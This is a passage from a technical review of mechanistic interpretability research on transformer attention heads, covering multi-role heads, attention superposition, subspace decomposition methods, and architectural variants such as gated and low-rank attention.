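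These figures overstate the number of operations. Pande and colleagues explain the overlap between local and grammatical heads partly by noting that grammatically related words are often close together. A head that always attends to the next token will often attend from a subject to its verb, so it gets both labels for the same behaviour. Voita and colleagues guarded against this by comparing each head with a rule that always picks the token at a fixed distance, but Pande and colleagues did not. Attention to delimiters may not be an operation at all, since heads often attend to these tokens when they have no information to move.

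### Forcing attention in translation models

An intervention can test whether a head is useful in more than one way. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied four language models translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. They chose sentences in which the right word depends on context, for instance when "it" needs a masculine or feminine pronoun in the translation. They forced a head to give 99 percent of its attention from one chosen token to another, such as from the ambiguous pronoun to the noun it refers to, and measured whether the model preferred the correct translation more often.

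Trying every combination of head and token pair would have taken thousands of runs per model. The researchers therefore used gradients to predict which changes would help, and for most phenomena tested only the most promising 3 percent. They found what they call "general-purpose" heads, which improve accuracy when forced to attend between different kinds of token pairs, in different languages and for different grammatical problems. Two examples are heads 6 and 14 in layer 18 of EuroLLM 1.7B. (The effects for two of the four problems, formality and inflection, were not statistically significant.)

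A different task gave a similar result. When the same model had to complete sentences with the right person's name, one head in layer 20 increased the preference for the correct name under five different forced attention patterns.

Forced attention shows what a head could usefully move but doesn't show what it normally moves. Maka and colleagues suggest that the outputs of a general-purpose head share some component that helps with several tasks. If so, the head may have one broad OV operation that is useful from many sources, rather than several unrelated operations. The experiments also show a weakness in labeling a head's role from its attention pattern alone. Some heads attended strongly between the relevant tokens, but changing that attention had no significant effect on accuracy, possibly because other heads perform the same function.

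### How several operations fit in one head

A head can keep operations apart by using different parts of its query and key space for each. Suppose that a query and a key each consist of two parts in perpendicular subspaces, $q = q_A + q_B$ and $k = k_A + k_B$. The cross terms are zero, so

$$q \cdot k = q_A \cdot k_A + q_B \cdot k_B.$$

A head can match one property in one subspace and a second property in another, and the attention score is the sum of the two matches. If a property is absent from the current text, its subspace adds nothing to the score. A head with 128 dimensions has room for many small subspaces, and they can overlap if some interference is acceptable.

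Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a way to find such a subspace when the researcher already knows which property to look for. It has four steps:

1. Collect queries, and for each one find a key $k^+$ that matches it in the chosen property and a key $k^-$ that does not. Keep other properties the same in both keys.
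2. Average the products $q\,k^T$ over all matching pairs to get a matrix $C^+$, and over all non-matching pairs to get $C^-$. Both are $d_{\text{head}}$ by $d_{\text{head}}$.
3. Subtract: $\Delta C = C^+ - C^-$. Whatever the other properties contribute is the same in both matrices and cancels.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$. The number of singular values needed to reach 99 percent of the sum of squares is the property's rank. The corresponding singular vectors span its subspaces on the query side and the key side.

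Take a head with two dimensions, where the first coordinate represents property A and the second represents an independent property B, each as +1 or −1. To find A, let every key match its query in B. Then

$$C^+ = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}, \quad C^- = \begin{bmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}, \quad \Delta C = \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The result has rank 1 and picks out the first coordinate. The contribution of B has disappeared, even though B matched in every pair.

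### What the method recovers

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads they had trained on an artificial task. Each of 16 items carried two hidden codes, and the head had to find the item whose codes matched the query. When the two codes together needed no more dimensions than the head had, the method recovered the correct rank of each. To check the subspaces, they swapped the components of the correct item's key in both subspaces with those of another item's key, and all the attention moved to the other item. When the codes needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition and the method no longer recovered the ranks.

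They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, whose heads have 128 dimensions. One experiment studied heads that attend to list items in a requested category, such as fruits. Each of five categories had rank 1. Exchanging the keys' components in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved much of the attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, far more than the same exchange did in a random subspace. Some of the attention did not move, so these heads also use something outside this subspace.

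In the other experiment, each prompt described nine objects in nine labelled boxes, followed by a question about which box held a given object. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30 percent of the time. A head can find the box by the object's position in the list ("the second one") or by its identity ("the jam"). The subspace for position usually had rank 2 or 3, and the one for identity had rank 9 or 10. Exchanging either component moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. Together, the two subspaces take up about a tenth of the head's dimensions. Lee and colleagues also ran the category and box interventions on Qwen 3-4B Instruct, but they give ranks only for Llama.

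This is direct evidence that a head can combine separate signals in small subspaces, and it shows how few dimensions each signal needs. It isn't evidence that the heads have unrelated roles, because position and identity are two ways of finding the same box, and selecting fruits or animals is one operation with different inputs. To show that a multi-role head works this way, researchers would have to find separate subspaces for two unrelated operations in one head, such as succession and acronyms in the Pythia head. The method could do this, but it can't count a head's operations, because the researcher has to name each property in advance. It also covers only where a head attends, not what information it moves.

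### Splitting a head by singular vectors

Singular value decomposition of a head's own weights needs no such list. Lee and colleagues describe two papers that use it. *Talking heads* (Merullo et al., 2024) decomposes attention weights and looks for singular vectors that align across heads, treating alignment as a sign that one head passes information to another. *Beyond components* (Ahmad et al., 2025) extends this to MLPs and treats low-rank subspaces as the units of a computation. In this approach, one head can take part in several computations through different singular vectors.

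However, singular vectors can mix a head's operations even if the features involved are perpendicular to one another. Suppose an OV matrix moves feature $a_1$ to $b_1$ and feature $a_2$ to $b_2$ with equal strength, where the two input directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the two outputs. Then

$$b_1a_1^T + b_2a_2^T = \tfrac12 (b_1+b_2)(a_1+a_2)^T + \tfrac12 (b_1-b_2)(a_1-a_2)^T.$$

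Both sides are valid singular value decompositions of the same matrix, but each piece on the right mixes the two operations. The decomposition is unique only when the two operations differ in strength. The same ambiguity affects QK matrices. In GPT-2, their singular values are often close together, so a small change in the weights can produce quite different singular vectors.

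## Operations spread over several heads

Some heads may perform only part of an operation that other heads complete, in which case they make sense only together.

### Redundancy, distribution and attention superposition

Heads can share work in three ways. With redundancy, several heads do the same thing. With distribution, several heads perform one operation jointly, and each contributes a part that the others lack. With attention superposition, a layer performs more operations than it has heads, so each head takes part in several operations and each operation draws on several heads. Suppose two heads both attend to the previous word:

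| Arrangement | Head A moves | Head B moves | Effect of ablating head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Number and tense | Number and tense | A weaker signal, but no information lost |
| Distribution | Number and tense | Gender and case | Gender and case lost |
| Attention superposition | A mixture of three operations | A different mixture of the same three | All three operations get worse |

Papers differ on what counts as attention superposition. He and colleagues use the term whenever operations are spread over several heads and heads contain several operations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reserve it for layers that perform more computations than they have heads, and they add that this might not happen in general. Under their stricter definition, finding an operation that spans several heads is not enough to establish superposition.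 One must also count the layer's operations, and the count depends on what is treated as one operation.

### Five operations in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic described a toy model in which two heads learn to approximate five. The researchers created five operations, each with its own OV matrix and, for every sample, its own random attention pattern. Both were sparse, with mostly zero entries. The target output was the sum of the five operations, followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The two-head model received the five patterns instead of computing queries and keys. It learned ten weights, which it used to blend both the patterns and the OV matrices into two heads.

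Some algebra shows what this blending does. Let operation $k$ have the pattern $P_k$ and the OV matrix $M_k$, and let the vector $m_k$ hold its two mixing weights, one for each head. If $X$ is the table of residual vectors, with one row for each position, the two heads together produce (before the ReLU)

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{l} (m_k \cdot m_l)\; P_k\, X\, M_l^{T}.$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the five correct operations. In every other term, the layer attends where one operation should but copies what a different operation should. The strength of this error is the dot product of the two operations' mixing vectors.

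With only two operations, the errors can cancel completely. If $m_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $m_2 = (0.71, -0.71)$, head A performs half of each correct operation and adds two errors of strength 0.5. Head B does the same, but with errors of strength −0.5. The layer's output is exactly right, although each head alone looks like a confused mixture. Anthropic had already warned in its May 2023 notes that a partial interpretation of such a layer can be misleading.

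Five vectors in two dimensions can't all be perpendicular. If they pointed in evenly spaced directions, 72 degrees apart, each would have a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. These nonzero dot products cause errors, but sparse patterns make most of the errors rare, and the ReLU removes negative errors where the correct value is zero. When Anthropic plotted the learned weights, the arrangement strongly resembled one it had earlier found for features in superposition. With dense OV matrices, it mostly saw no such arrangement, presumably because the errors then affect nearly every coordinate.

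The toy model shows that superposition over heads can be beneficial, but it leaves out the hardest step, which is producing each head's blended pattern from queries and keys. Real attention weights also can't be negative, whereas head B in the two-operation example subtracts one pattern from another. Finally, real attention layers have no ReLU directly after them.

Real heads can still cancel each other's errors by writing opposite outputs, as in the two-head solution for "keep … in mind". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), which worked out that solution, also withdrew some of the earlier interpretation, expressing uncertainty about whether "attention head superposition" was the best description of the example. Together, the heads promote the continuation only if "keep" is present, which looks more like one operation spread over two heads than many operations squeezed into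 them.

### Features that need several heads

Jermyn and colleagues trained their replacement for an attention layer, with 100,000 features, on an 18-layer transformer language model. When they restricted each feature to one head instead of a mixture of heads, the replacement needed more active features, and the features were harder to interpret because they more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

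This result is clearer evidence for operations being spread over several heads than for superposition in the strict sense, because the 100,000 features don't each correspond to a separate operation. Many of the induction features relied on nearly the same mixture of heads and differed only in what they moved, so they could all belong to one operation.

Operations may also extend over several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layer 4, one on those of layer 10, and one on both together. At the same accuracy, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. This shows that the layers have much in common, but not that they divide an operation between them, because a joint autoencoder could also need half as many features if both layers moved exactly the same information. The researchers chose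 these two layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so other pairs may share less.

### A layer rebuilt from thousands of narrow units

He and colleagues replaced whole attention layers with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa unit has an attention pattern and a rank-1 OV matrix, so it reads one direction at the source and writes one direction at the destination. A layer has thousands of units, but only the most active ones at each position contribute to the output. They trained these layers on 800 million tokens per model to reproduce the outputs of the original attention layers.

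| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK matrices per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Query and key dimension | 64 | 128 |

In the Pythia version, each group of 64 units shares one QK matrix, so the units are not fully independent. A group resembles an ordinary head in which only some of the 64 value dimensions are active at a time. The replacement layer has eight times as many parameters as the original, and most of its units were inactive.

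To see how the units relate to the original heads, He and colleagues calculated what share of each unit's output came from each head in Pythia-160M, then counted the fewest heads that together supplied more than 90 percent. The main text says that about 25 percent of the units are spread over several heads, but in the appendix the share is about half: a quarter of the units come mainly from two heads, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. The 25 percent therefore seems to cover only units that draw on at least three heads. However, the 90 percent threshold is strict, since a unit that gets 89 percent of its output from one head counts as spread over at least two.

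One Lorsa unit performs induction only for the word "you", and it draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, though by the paper's measure head 5.0 contributes more than six times as much to induction in general. Other units perform induction for last names, for abbreviations or in Italian. The layer has far more operations than heads if each of these counts as a separate operation, but not if induction counts only once. The number of Lorsa units is therefore not enough to determine whether a layer is in superposition.

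A unit can also be too narrow to perform a recognisable operation alone. When Llama-3.1-8B completes "36+62=", six units bring the two numbers to the equals sign, three for each number. For 36, one unit responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 fits all three. The model's replacement layers thus split the single operation of moving a number over several units.

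To test the units' interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe a unit from examples and then use the description to predict the unit's activity on other text. They compared 100 Lorsa units with 100 sparse autoencoder features in each layer of Pythia-160M. Each layer had two comparisons, one for when the unit or feature is active and one for which earlier tokens contribute to it. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and about the same in 15. By this measure, Lorsa units were about as interpretable as autoencoder features. Unlike those features, each unit also has a single attention pattern, shared with the rest of its group, even when its output comes from several original heads.

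### Choosing a source takes several dimensions

He and colleagues would have preferred units with a rank-1 QK matrix as well as a rank-1 OV matrix, but performance fell sharply when they reduced the query and key dimension below the original 64. They kept the number of parameters constant by sharing each QK matrix among as many units as it has dimensions, so 64 units share a 64-dimensional matrix and 8 units share an 8-dimensional one. At 8 dimensions the Pythia layer has 768 separate QK matrices instead of 96, but the larger number did not make up for their lower rank.

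Choosing a source may therefore take several dimensions, as when an induction head has to match many different previous tokens. But the sharp fall below exactly 64 dimensions could have another explanation. Lorsa has to reproduce patterns from heads with 64-dimensional queries and keys, and each of those patterns may combine several operations. If so, the requirement would reflect the width of the original heads rather than the number of dimensions that any single operation takes.

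Jermyn and colleagues had similar difficulty rebuilding a head's attention scores as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each the product of one query feature and one key feature. They could not match the patterns well with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. About a thousand induction features contributed nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't help. They suspect that rank-1 pieces may be unable to reproduce the patterns with so few active features, but they could not rule out a problem with their training method.

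Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took the scores apart without requiring rank-1 pieces. They used a sparse autoencoder to write the residual vector at the destination as a sum of features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the one at the source as a sum of features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$. Because the score is bilinear, it becomes

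$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; f_i^{T} W_{QK}\, g_j,$$

plus terms for the autoencoder's bias and errors. Each entry in this sum gives the contribution of one pair of features.

In one example, Claude Haiku 3.5 reads about visits to "Aunt Mary Sue" and later has to continue "Aunt Mary". Two pairs of features help the relevant heads attend to "Sue":

| Feature at the destination | Source feature: token after "Mary" | Source feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
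|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Strong | Weak |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Weak | Strong |

A rank-1 table can't have this pattern. In any two-by-two table of rank 1, the products of the two diagonals are equal, so two strong entries on one diagonal rule out two weak ones on the other. Kamath and colleagues concluded that the rank here is at least 2, and they found further pairs contributing. Two dimensions are far fewer than 64, but Lee and colleagues found that heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct used 9 or 10 dimensions to match a single property, an object's identity. These results indicate that attending to the right token usually takes more than one dimension, though not necessarily the whole width of a head.

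### When other heads compensate

Kamath and colleagues also measured how much each head contributes to the connection between a feature at one token and a feature at another in the next layer. With source feature $v_s$ and target feature $v_t$, active at strengths $a_s$ and $a_t$, the contribution of head $h$ is

$$a_s\, a_t\; \left(v_t^{T}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\right) A^{h}_{ts},$$

where $A^{h}_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Several heads in a layer can carry the same connection, and in the examples a fairly small set of heads usually did.

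They then tested such a set on a prompt in which Claude has to repeat the name of "Aunt Sally". In 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, they reduced the influence of features for the names of aunts and uncles on the keys at "Sally". Claude stopped repeating the name and suggested generic names for an aunt instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect.

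The difference suggests that some heads are redundant. Without the freeze, later heads apparently begin to attend to the name once the usual heads stop, so an experimenter has to intervene on them too. Kamath and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis that they did not examine in detail. If it is correct, an experimenter must change more heads than normally perform the operation. More than half of the heads changed in the "Aunt Sally" experiment may have mattered only as replacements.

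### Parts of the weights that span heads

Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into a sum of rank-1 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They trained the parts to meet three requirements. The parts must add up to the original matrix, apart from a remainder that the method tracks separately. The model should need as few of them as possible for any one token. Removing the parts it doesn't need must leave its output unchanged, even when an adversarial procedure chooses which of those parts to remove to do the most damage.

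The number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the maximum number of parts from half to four times that of their main run. This is a reason to think the parts reflect something in the model, because an arbitrary division would probably have become finer as the maximum rose.

A part of the query matrix can belong to several heads because the model stores the query matrices of all heads in a layer as one large matrix. Each part then reads a single direction $v$ of the residual stream and writes a vector $u$ with a separate slice $u^h$ for each head. The same holds for keys, so a head's QK matrix becomes

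$$W_{QK}^{h} = \sum_{c}\sum_{c'} \left(u_{Q,c}^{h} \cdot u_{K,c'}^{h}\right)\, v_{Q,c}\, v_{K,c'}^{T}.$$

The directions $v$ are the same for every head, and only the number in brackets differs. That number measures how strongly a query part and a key part interact in a given head. It also depends on the distance between the tokens, because the model uses rotary position embeddings.

In layer 1, the decomposition found 15 query parts, 48 key parts, 226 value parts and 97 output parts in use. No query or key part had all its weight in one head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this weak evidence that heads work jointly, since a part can have nonzero weight in a head without having any effect there. Training also penalises each additional part the model needs, so when several heads happen to read the same direction, the method favours one part that spans them over a separate part for each. The result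 is therefore stronger evidence that heads read common directions than that they cooperate.

Their best evidence for cooperation concerns attention to recent tokens. Query part 316 matters on 96.7 percent of tokens and key part 329 on 99.8 percent, so both respond to almost any text. They interact strongly when two tokens are close together and weakly or negatively when they are far apart. This pattern is strongest in head 1, which gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token, but other heads show it too. Ablating query part 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query part made no visible difference.

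The same query part also pairs with key part 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words. This pair makes heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 attend to those a few tokens back, and head 2 attends slightly to very recent ones. Head 1 also takes part, so it contributes to at least two distributed operations.

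Query part 308, by contrast, has most of its weight in head 3, with some in head 5 and a negligible amount elsewhere. It responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and it matters mainly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. Because the method can find parts that are nearly local to one head, the wide spread of the recent-token pair is more informative. But Bushnaq and colleagues analysed only three attention behaviours in detail, in one layer of one small model, which is too few to show that the layer performs more operations than it has heads.

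### Same tokens, different directions

If several heads attend to the previous token, they could copy the same information from it or different information. Comparing their read subspaces helps distinguish these cases.

Yamagiwa and colleagues measure the overlap between two subspaces with the projection kernel. It starts by finding the two directions, one in each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. It then finds the next closest pair among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and continues until it has as many pairs as the subspaces have dimensions, $m$. The kernel adds up the squared cosines of the angles:

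$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i.$$

Identical subspaces score $m$ and perpendicular ones score 0. If each subspace is spanned by coordinate axes, the score is the number of axes they share. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream score about $64 \times 64 / 768 = 5.3$. If two heads have the same attention pattern, a score near 64 between their value subspaces would mean that they read the same information, and a score near 5 would mean that they read largely unrelated information.

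Yamagiwa and colleagues mainly used the kernel to compare what one head writes with what a head in a later layer reads. In a two-layer model, the kernel identified two previous-token heads that both write into the subspace from which the strongest induction head computes its keys. An older measure showed only one of these connections clearly because it gives more weight to directions with large singular values. Even a simple induction mechanism can therefore use two previous-token heads, though the kernel does not show whether they supply different information.

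Bushnaq and colleagues used a related measure that gives more weight to directions along which the residual vectors vary most. Among the layer 1 heads that attend to recent tokens, the read subspaces overlapped about as much as random subspaces or slightly less, and the write subspaces overlapped about as much or slightly more. The researchers call these differences very weak. Still, the heads are clearly not duplicates, because duplicates would overlap far more than random subspaces do.

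### The rank limit as a cause of spreading

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model may use several heads to read more information than a single head could. This is mathematically possible because heads with the same attention pattern act like one head whose OV matrix is the sum of theirs, and that sum can have a higher rank than one head allows. Two GPT-2 heads with the same pattern can therefore move 128 dimensions of the previous token's vector instead of 64.

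On this account, the rank limit counts against the hypothesis that each head performs one operation. If an operation has to move more information than one head can carry, the model must spread it over several, and it must do so more often when heads are narrower. A skip-trigram still fits in one head because it needs only one value dimension, and copying a token's identity can fit into 64 dimensions. The limit most affects operations that pass on much of what the model has computed about a token, as previous-token heads may do. Adler's argument about interference gives a separate reason to use many heads, but it concerns where heads attend.

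The overlap measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't strongly favour it. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's residual stream overlap little, so heads would read mostly different information even if they had developed without any division of labour. If the rank limit caused the spreading, heads with the same attention pattern should overlap clearly less than random subspaces do, but so far they overlap only slightly less.

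Each of these heads might instead perform its own operation, even though they all attend to the previous token. One head might pass on that token's identity for induction, while another passes on its grammatical number to help predict the next verb. To distinguish this from one wide operation split by the rank limit, researchers would have to find out whether later layers use the heads' outputs together or separately.

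## What happens when the size or form of heads is changed

If low rank makes heads simple, a model with narrow heads should have more single-role heads than an otherwise equal model with wide ones.

### The direct test

To check this, researchers could train several models on the same text, with the same d_model and number of attention weights, and vary only the head dimension. They would then find the best single description of each head and measure how much of the head's effect on ordinary text it explains. No published study appears to have done this. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, for example, varied the head dimension in BERT but measured only performance.

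This test would not separate the effect of head dimension from the effect of the number of heads. With a fixed number of weights, halving the head dimension doubles the number of heads, so each head might do less simply because more heads share the work. A second series of models could vary the head dimension while keeping the number of heads fixed and letting the number of weights change.

The closest experiment is in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026). They trained small language models with 4 to 16 heads per layer at a total width of 512, so the head dimension fell from 128 to 32. They averaged each head's attention pattern over many texts, and defined specialisation as one minus the cosine between two heads' patterns, averaged over all pairs. Specialisation rose from 0.42 with 4 heads to 0.85 with 16.

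This score measures how much heads differ from one another, not how many roles each head has. A head with many roles can still differ from all the others, and two heads that only attend to the previous token would lower the score. Averaging over texts also hides behaviour that depends on content. An induction head attends to a different position in each text, so little of its behaviour remains in the average.

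The architecture is unusual too. It cuts the residual vector into one block per head. A head's value is a weighted sum of these blocks, and the head adds the result to every block with a second set of weights. Leaving out normalisation, the OV matrix of a head is

$$W_{OV} = (a\,b^T) \otimes I_{d_{\text{head}}},$$

where $b$ holds the weights for reading and $a$ the weights for writing. The symbol $\otimes$ means that each entry of the small table $a\,b^T$ becomes that number times an identity matrix. This matrix has rank $d_{\text{head}}$, the highest possible, but few free numbers: 7 in a model with 4 heads and 31 in a model with 16. In an ordinary model of this width, narrowing the heads from 128 to 32 dimensions would reduce the free numbers in each OV matrix from 114,688 to 31,744. Here it increases them, so the result may not carry over to ordinary heads.

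Kerce and Fox also report a loss of 2.84 for the model with six heads, but 2.48 in another experiment with what looks like nearly the same setup. This unexplained gap is six times the difference in loss between 4 and 16 heads.

### More heads or fewer

Most other studies that vary the number of heads measure only how well the model performs. In *SAS* (2025), a model with a d_model of 768 had a perplexity of 6.08 with one full-rank head and 5.82 with twelve low-rank heads. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) Perplexity rose again as the number of heads increased towards 96, where each head has only 8 dimensions under the usual rule of dividing d_model by the number of heads.

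Adler cites a related finding by Zhong and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-2 models of fixed width with different numbers of heads. Fewer, wider heads worsened performance with ordinary attention but improved it with a variant without softmax. This suggests that much of the benefit of many heads comes from their separate softmaxes, and that the narrowness of each head is a drawback of dividing a fixed width among more heads.

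*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) compares models that add five-digit numbers with two, three or four heads. With two heads, one head attends to several pairs of digits and so seems to perform several tasks. With three, the heads' attention patterns don't overlap, and ablating any head increases the loss. With four, two heads have the same pattern and seem to split one task between them. How many tasks a head performs may therefore depend on how the number of heads compares with the number of tasks, although the evidence is mainly attention patterns.

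Adding heads does not always add new kinds of computation. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies small models that infer a linear function from examples. In these models, all active heads perform the same kind of computation, some with the opposite sign, and the remaining heads do almost nothing. Models with several heads behave almost identically, regardless of the exact number.

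### Gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, start from the fact that $W_V$ and $W_O$ merge into one low-rank linear map. They argue that a nonlinearity between the two makes this map more expressive. Their best design multiplies the head's averaged value $r_i$ by a gate:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O\,(g_i \odot r_i), \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g x_i).$$

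The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns each entry of the gate into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate depends on the destination token.

Gating does not raise the rank. For each destination, the head applies the matrix $W_O\,\mathrm{diag}(g_i)\,W_V$, whose rank is still at most $d_{\text{head}}$, and every output stays in the same write subspace. A gated head therefore cannot approximate a function with outputs outside that subspace. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) nonetheless presents gates as a way past the rank limit, citing a theorem that networks with sigmoids can approximate any continuous function.

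The gate lets the OV matrix differ between destinations. This removes the error that makes an ordinary head promote "keep … in bay" along with "keep … in mind". Suppose the value of "keep" is $(1, 1)$, where the first dimension promotes "mind" and the second promotes "bay". A gate of $(1, 0)$ at "in" and $(0, 1)$ at "at" then promotes only "mind" after "in" and only "bay" after "at". A gated head can therefore combine operations that an ordinary head would mix up, which weakens one reason to expect specialised heads. It is unclear whether trained models do this.

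Qiu and colleagues tested many variants in 15-billion-parameter models trained on 400 billion tokens. Some are more informative about the low-rank explanation than the best design is.

| Change to the attention layer | Each head's map from source to output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | One fixed matrix | 6.026 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | One fixed matrix | 5.953 |
| SiLU, a simple nonlinearity, applied to $r_i$ | Nonlinear | 5.975 |
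| Gate that is the same for every input | One fixed matrix | 5.917 |
| Linear function of the current token added to $r_i$ | One fixed matrix, plus a term from the current token | 5.882 |
| One gate value per head | One fixed matrix, scaled at each destination | 5.792 |
| One gate value per dimension | A different matrix for each destination | 5.761 |

Adding a SiLU between $W_V$ and $W_O$ tests the argument most directly, because it introduces a nonlinearity and changes little else. It lowers perplexity by 0.051, compared with 0.265 for the full gate. A single gate value per head achieves 88 percent of the full gate's improvement, even though it only scales the low-rank map, since $W_O(g\,r) = g\,(W_O r)$.

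The gate that is the same for every input is even harder to reconcile with the argument. Qiu and colleagues attribute its gain to nonlinearity, but multiplying by constants is a linear operation, and $W_O$ could absorb them, so a model with this gate can't compute anything the baseline can't. Unless the gain is due to chance, it must come from how the model trains.

They also found that a gate placed after the output layer hardly helps, and they attribute this to the gate not being between the two matrices. But that gate also acts on the sum of all heads, so it cannot switch off a single head.

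The second explanation, that gates let heads contribute nothing when their output would not be useful, fits the results better. The average gate value in the best design is only 0.116. The share of attention that goes to the first token, a common default target, falls from 46.7 percent to 4.8 percent. Restricting the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could no longer close, removed about half of the improvement.

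### Raising the rank of the scores

Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, relaxed the limit more directly by replacing the QK matrix with one of higher rank, without using more weights. One of their designs, block tensor train, multiplies two matrices that each mix coordinates only within small blocks, and shuffles the coordinates in between. The shuffle spreads information across blocks, so the product can have full rank. With a d_model of 256 and eight heads, an ordinary QK matrix has 16,384 weights and a rank of at most 32. The smallest version of block tensor train has 8,192 weights and can have a rank of 256.

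The researchers trained models on the linear-function task from Garg and colleagues. Ordinary models with eight heads failed to learn it even with a d_model of 512. A single full-rank head succeeded at 512, and eight heads with the new matrices succeeded at 256. Amsel and colleagues' earlier comparison on this task changed both the number of heads and their rank. The new result separates the effects of these two changes and supports the bottleneck explanation for this task.

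Kuang and colleagues write that language models do "not seem to suffer" from the bottleneck. They did improve a character-level language model, but with a design that uses fewer dimensions for distant pairs. It compares two characters in different halves of a 1,024-character text in 32 dimensions, and two characters in the same block of eight in all 64. Computing the scores takes about 60 percent of the usual multiplications, and the model reaches a lower loss than standard attention for the same total compute. Half the dimensions were evidently enough for most distant comparisons, though characters are easier to tell apart than the tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000.

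### Latent and low-rank key-value attention

Some recent designs limit rank further to save memory. In multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, all heads compute their values from one short vector of $d_c$ numbers per token, so the OV matrices of a whole layer sum to a matrix of rank at most $d_c$.

O'Neill and colleagues compared this design with standard attention and with their own design, in which each head adds rank-$r$ corrections to shared matrices. They also trained models in which all heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. The table gives the loss at four model sizes.

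| Design | 128M | 1.2B | 2.5B | 6.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.903 | 2.530 | 2.389 | 2.319 |
| Latent attention | 2.901 | 2.564 | 2.392 | 2.377 |
| One shared key and value matrix | 2.929 | 2.573 | 2.408 | 2.304 |
| Shared matrices with low-rank corrections | 2.893 | 2.509 | 2.376 | 2.288 |

Latent attention matches standard attention at two sizes and does worse at the other two. Judging by the memory it uses, $d_c$ is only about a sixth of d_model in the three smaller models and a quarter in the largest. A severe limit on what a layer's heads can read together therefore does fairly little harm. At the largest size, even a model with a single shared value matrix has a lower loss than standard attention, although it does worse on benchmarks (33.4 percent on average, against 38.8).

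The design with low-rank corrections has the lowest loss at every size, but it doesn't raise the rank limit on any head. At 128 million parameters, its loss falls from 2.908 with $r = 8$ to 2.877 with $r = 128$, and O'Neill and colleagues conclude from varying $r$ that representational capacity limits performance. But 128 is the full head dimension, so a correction of that rank can turn the shared matrix into any other. The model can then compute the same functions as standard attention, yet its loss is 0.026 lower. Extra capacity can't explain that difference, so the shared matrix probably makes training easier.

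### Training for sparse connections

None of these experiments tested whether heads became simpler. Designs meant to make heads simpler mostly keep the head dimension the same and encourage sparsity.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training finished models so that they would use as few attention connections as possible. They gave every pair of positions in every head a gate that is open with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$. A closed gate sets the attention weight to zero after the softmax, so a head can also attend to nothing. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss near a target.

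GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. On the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, that is an average of about five or nine connections per head, depending on whether the percentage counts masked pairs. OLMo-7B, a larger model, kept 0.44 percent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

The sparse models also had smaller circuits, meaning the sets of components that account for at least 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer on a task. These circuits had up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components. When the sparse GPT-2 repeated a string of letters, the few heads left in its circuit showed the typical induction pattern.

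The head dimension stayed the same, so the rank limit can't explain the change. Circuits could also become smaller even if heads take on more roles. If training moves the work of many heads into a few, each task needs fewer heads, but each remaining head may serve more tasks.

### Constraining what a head moves

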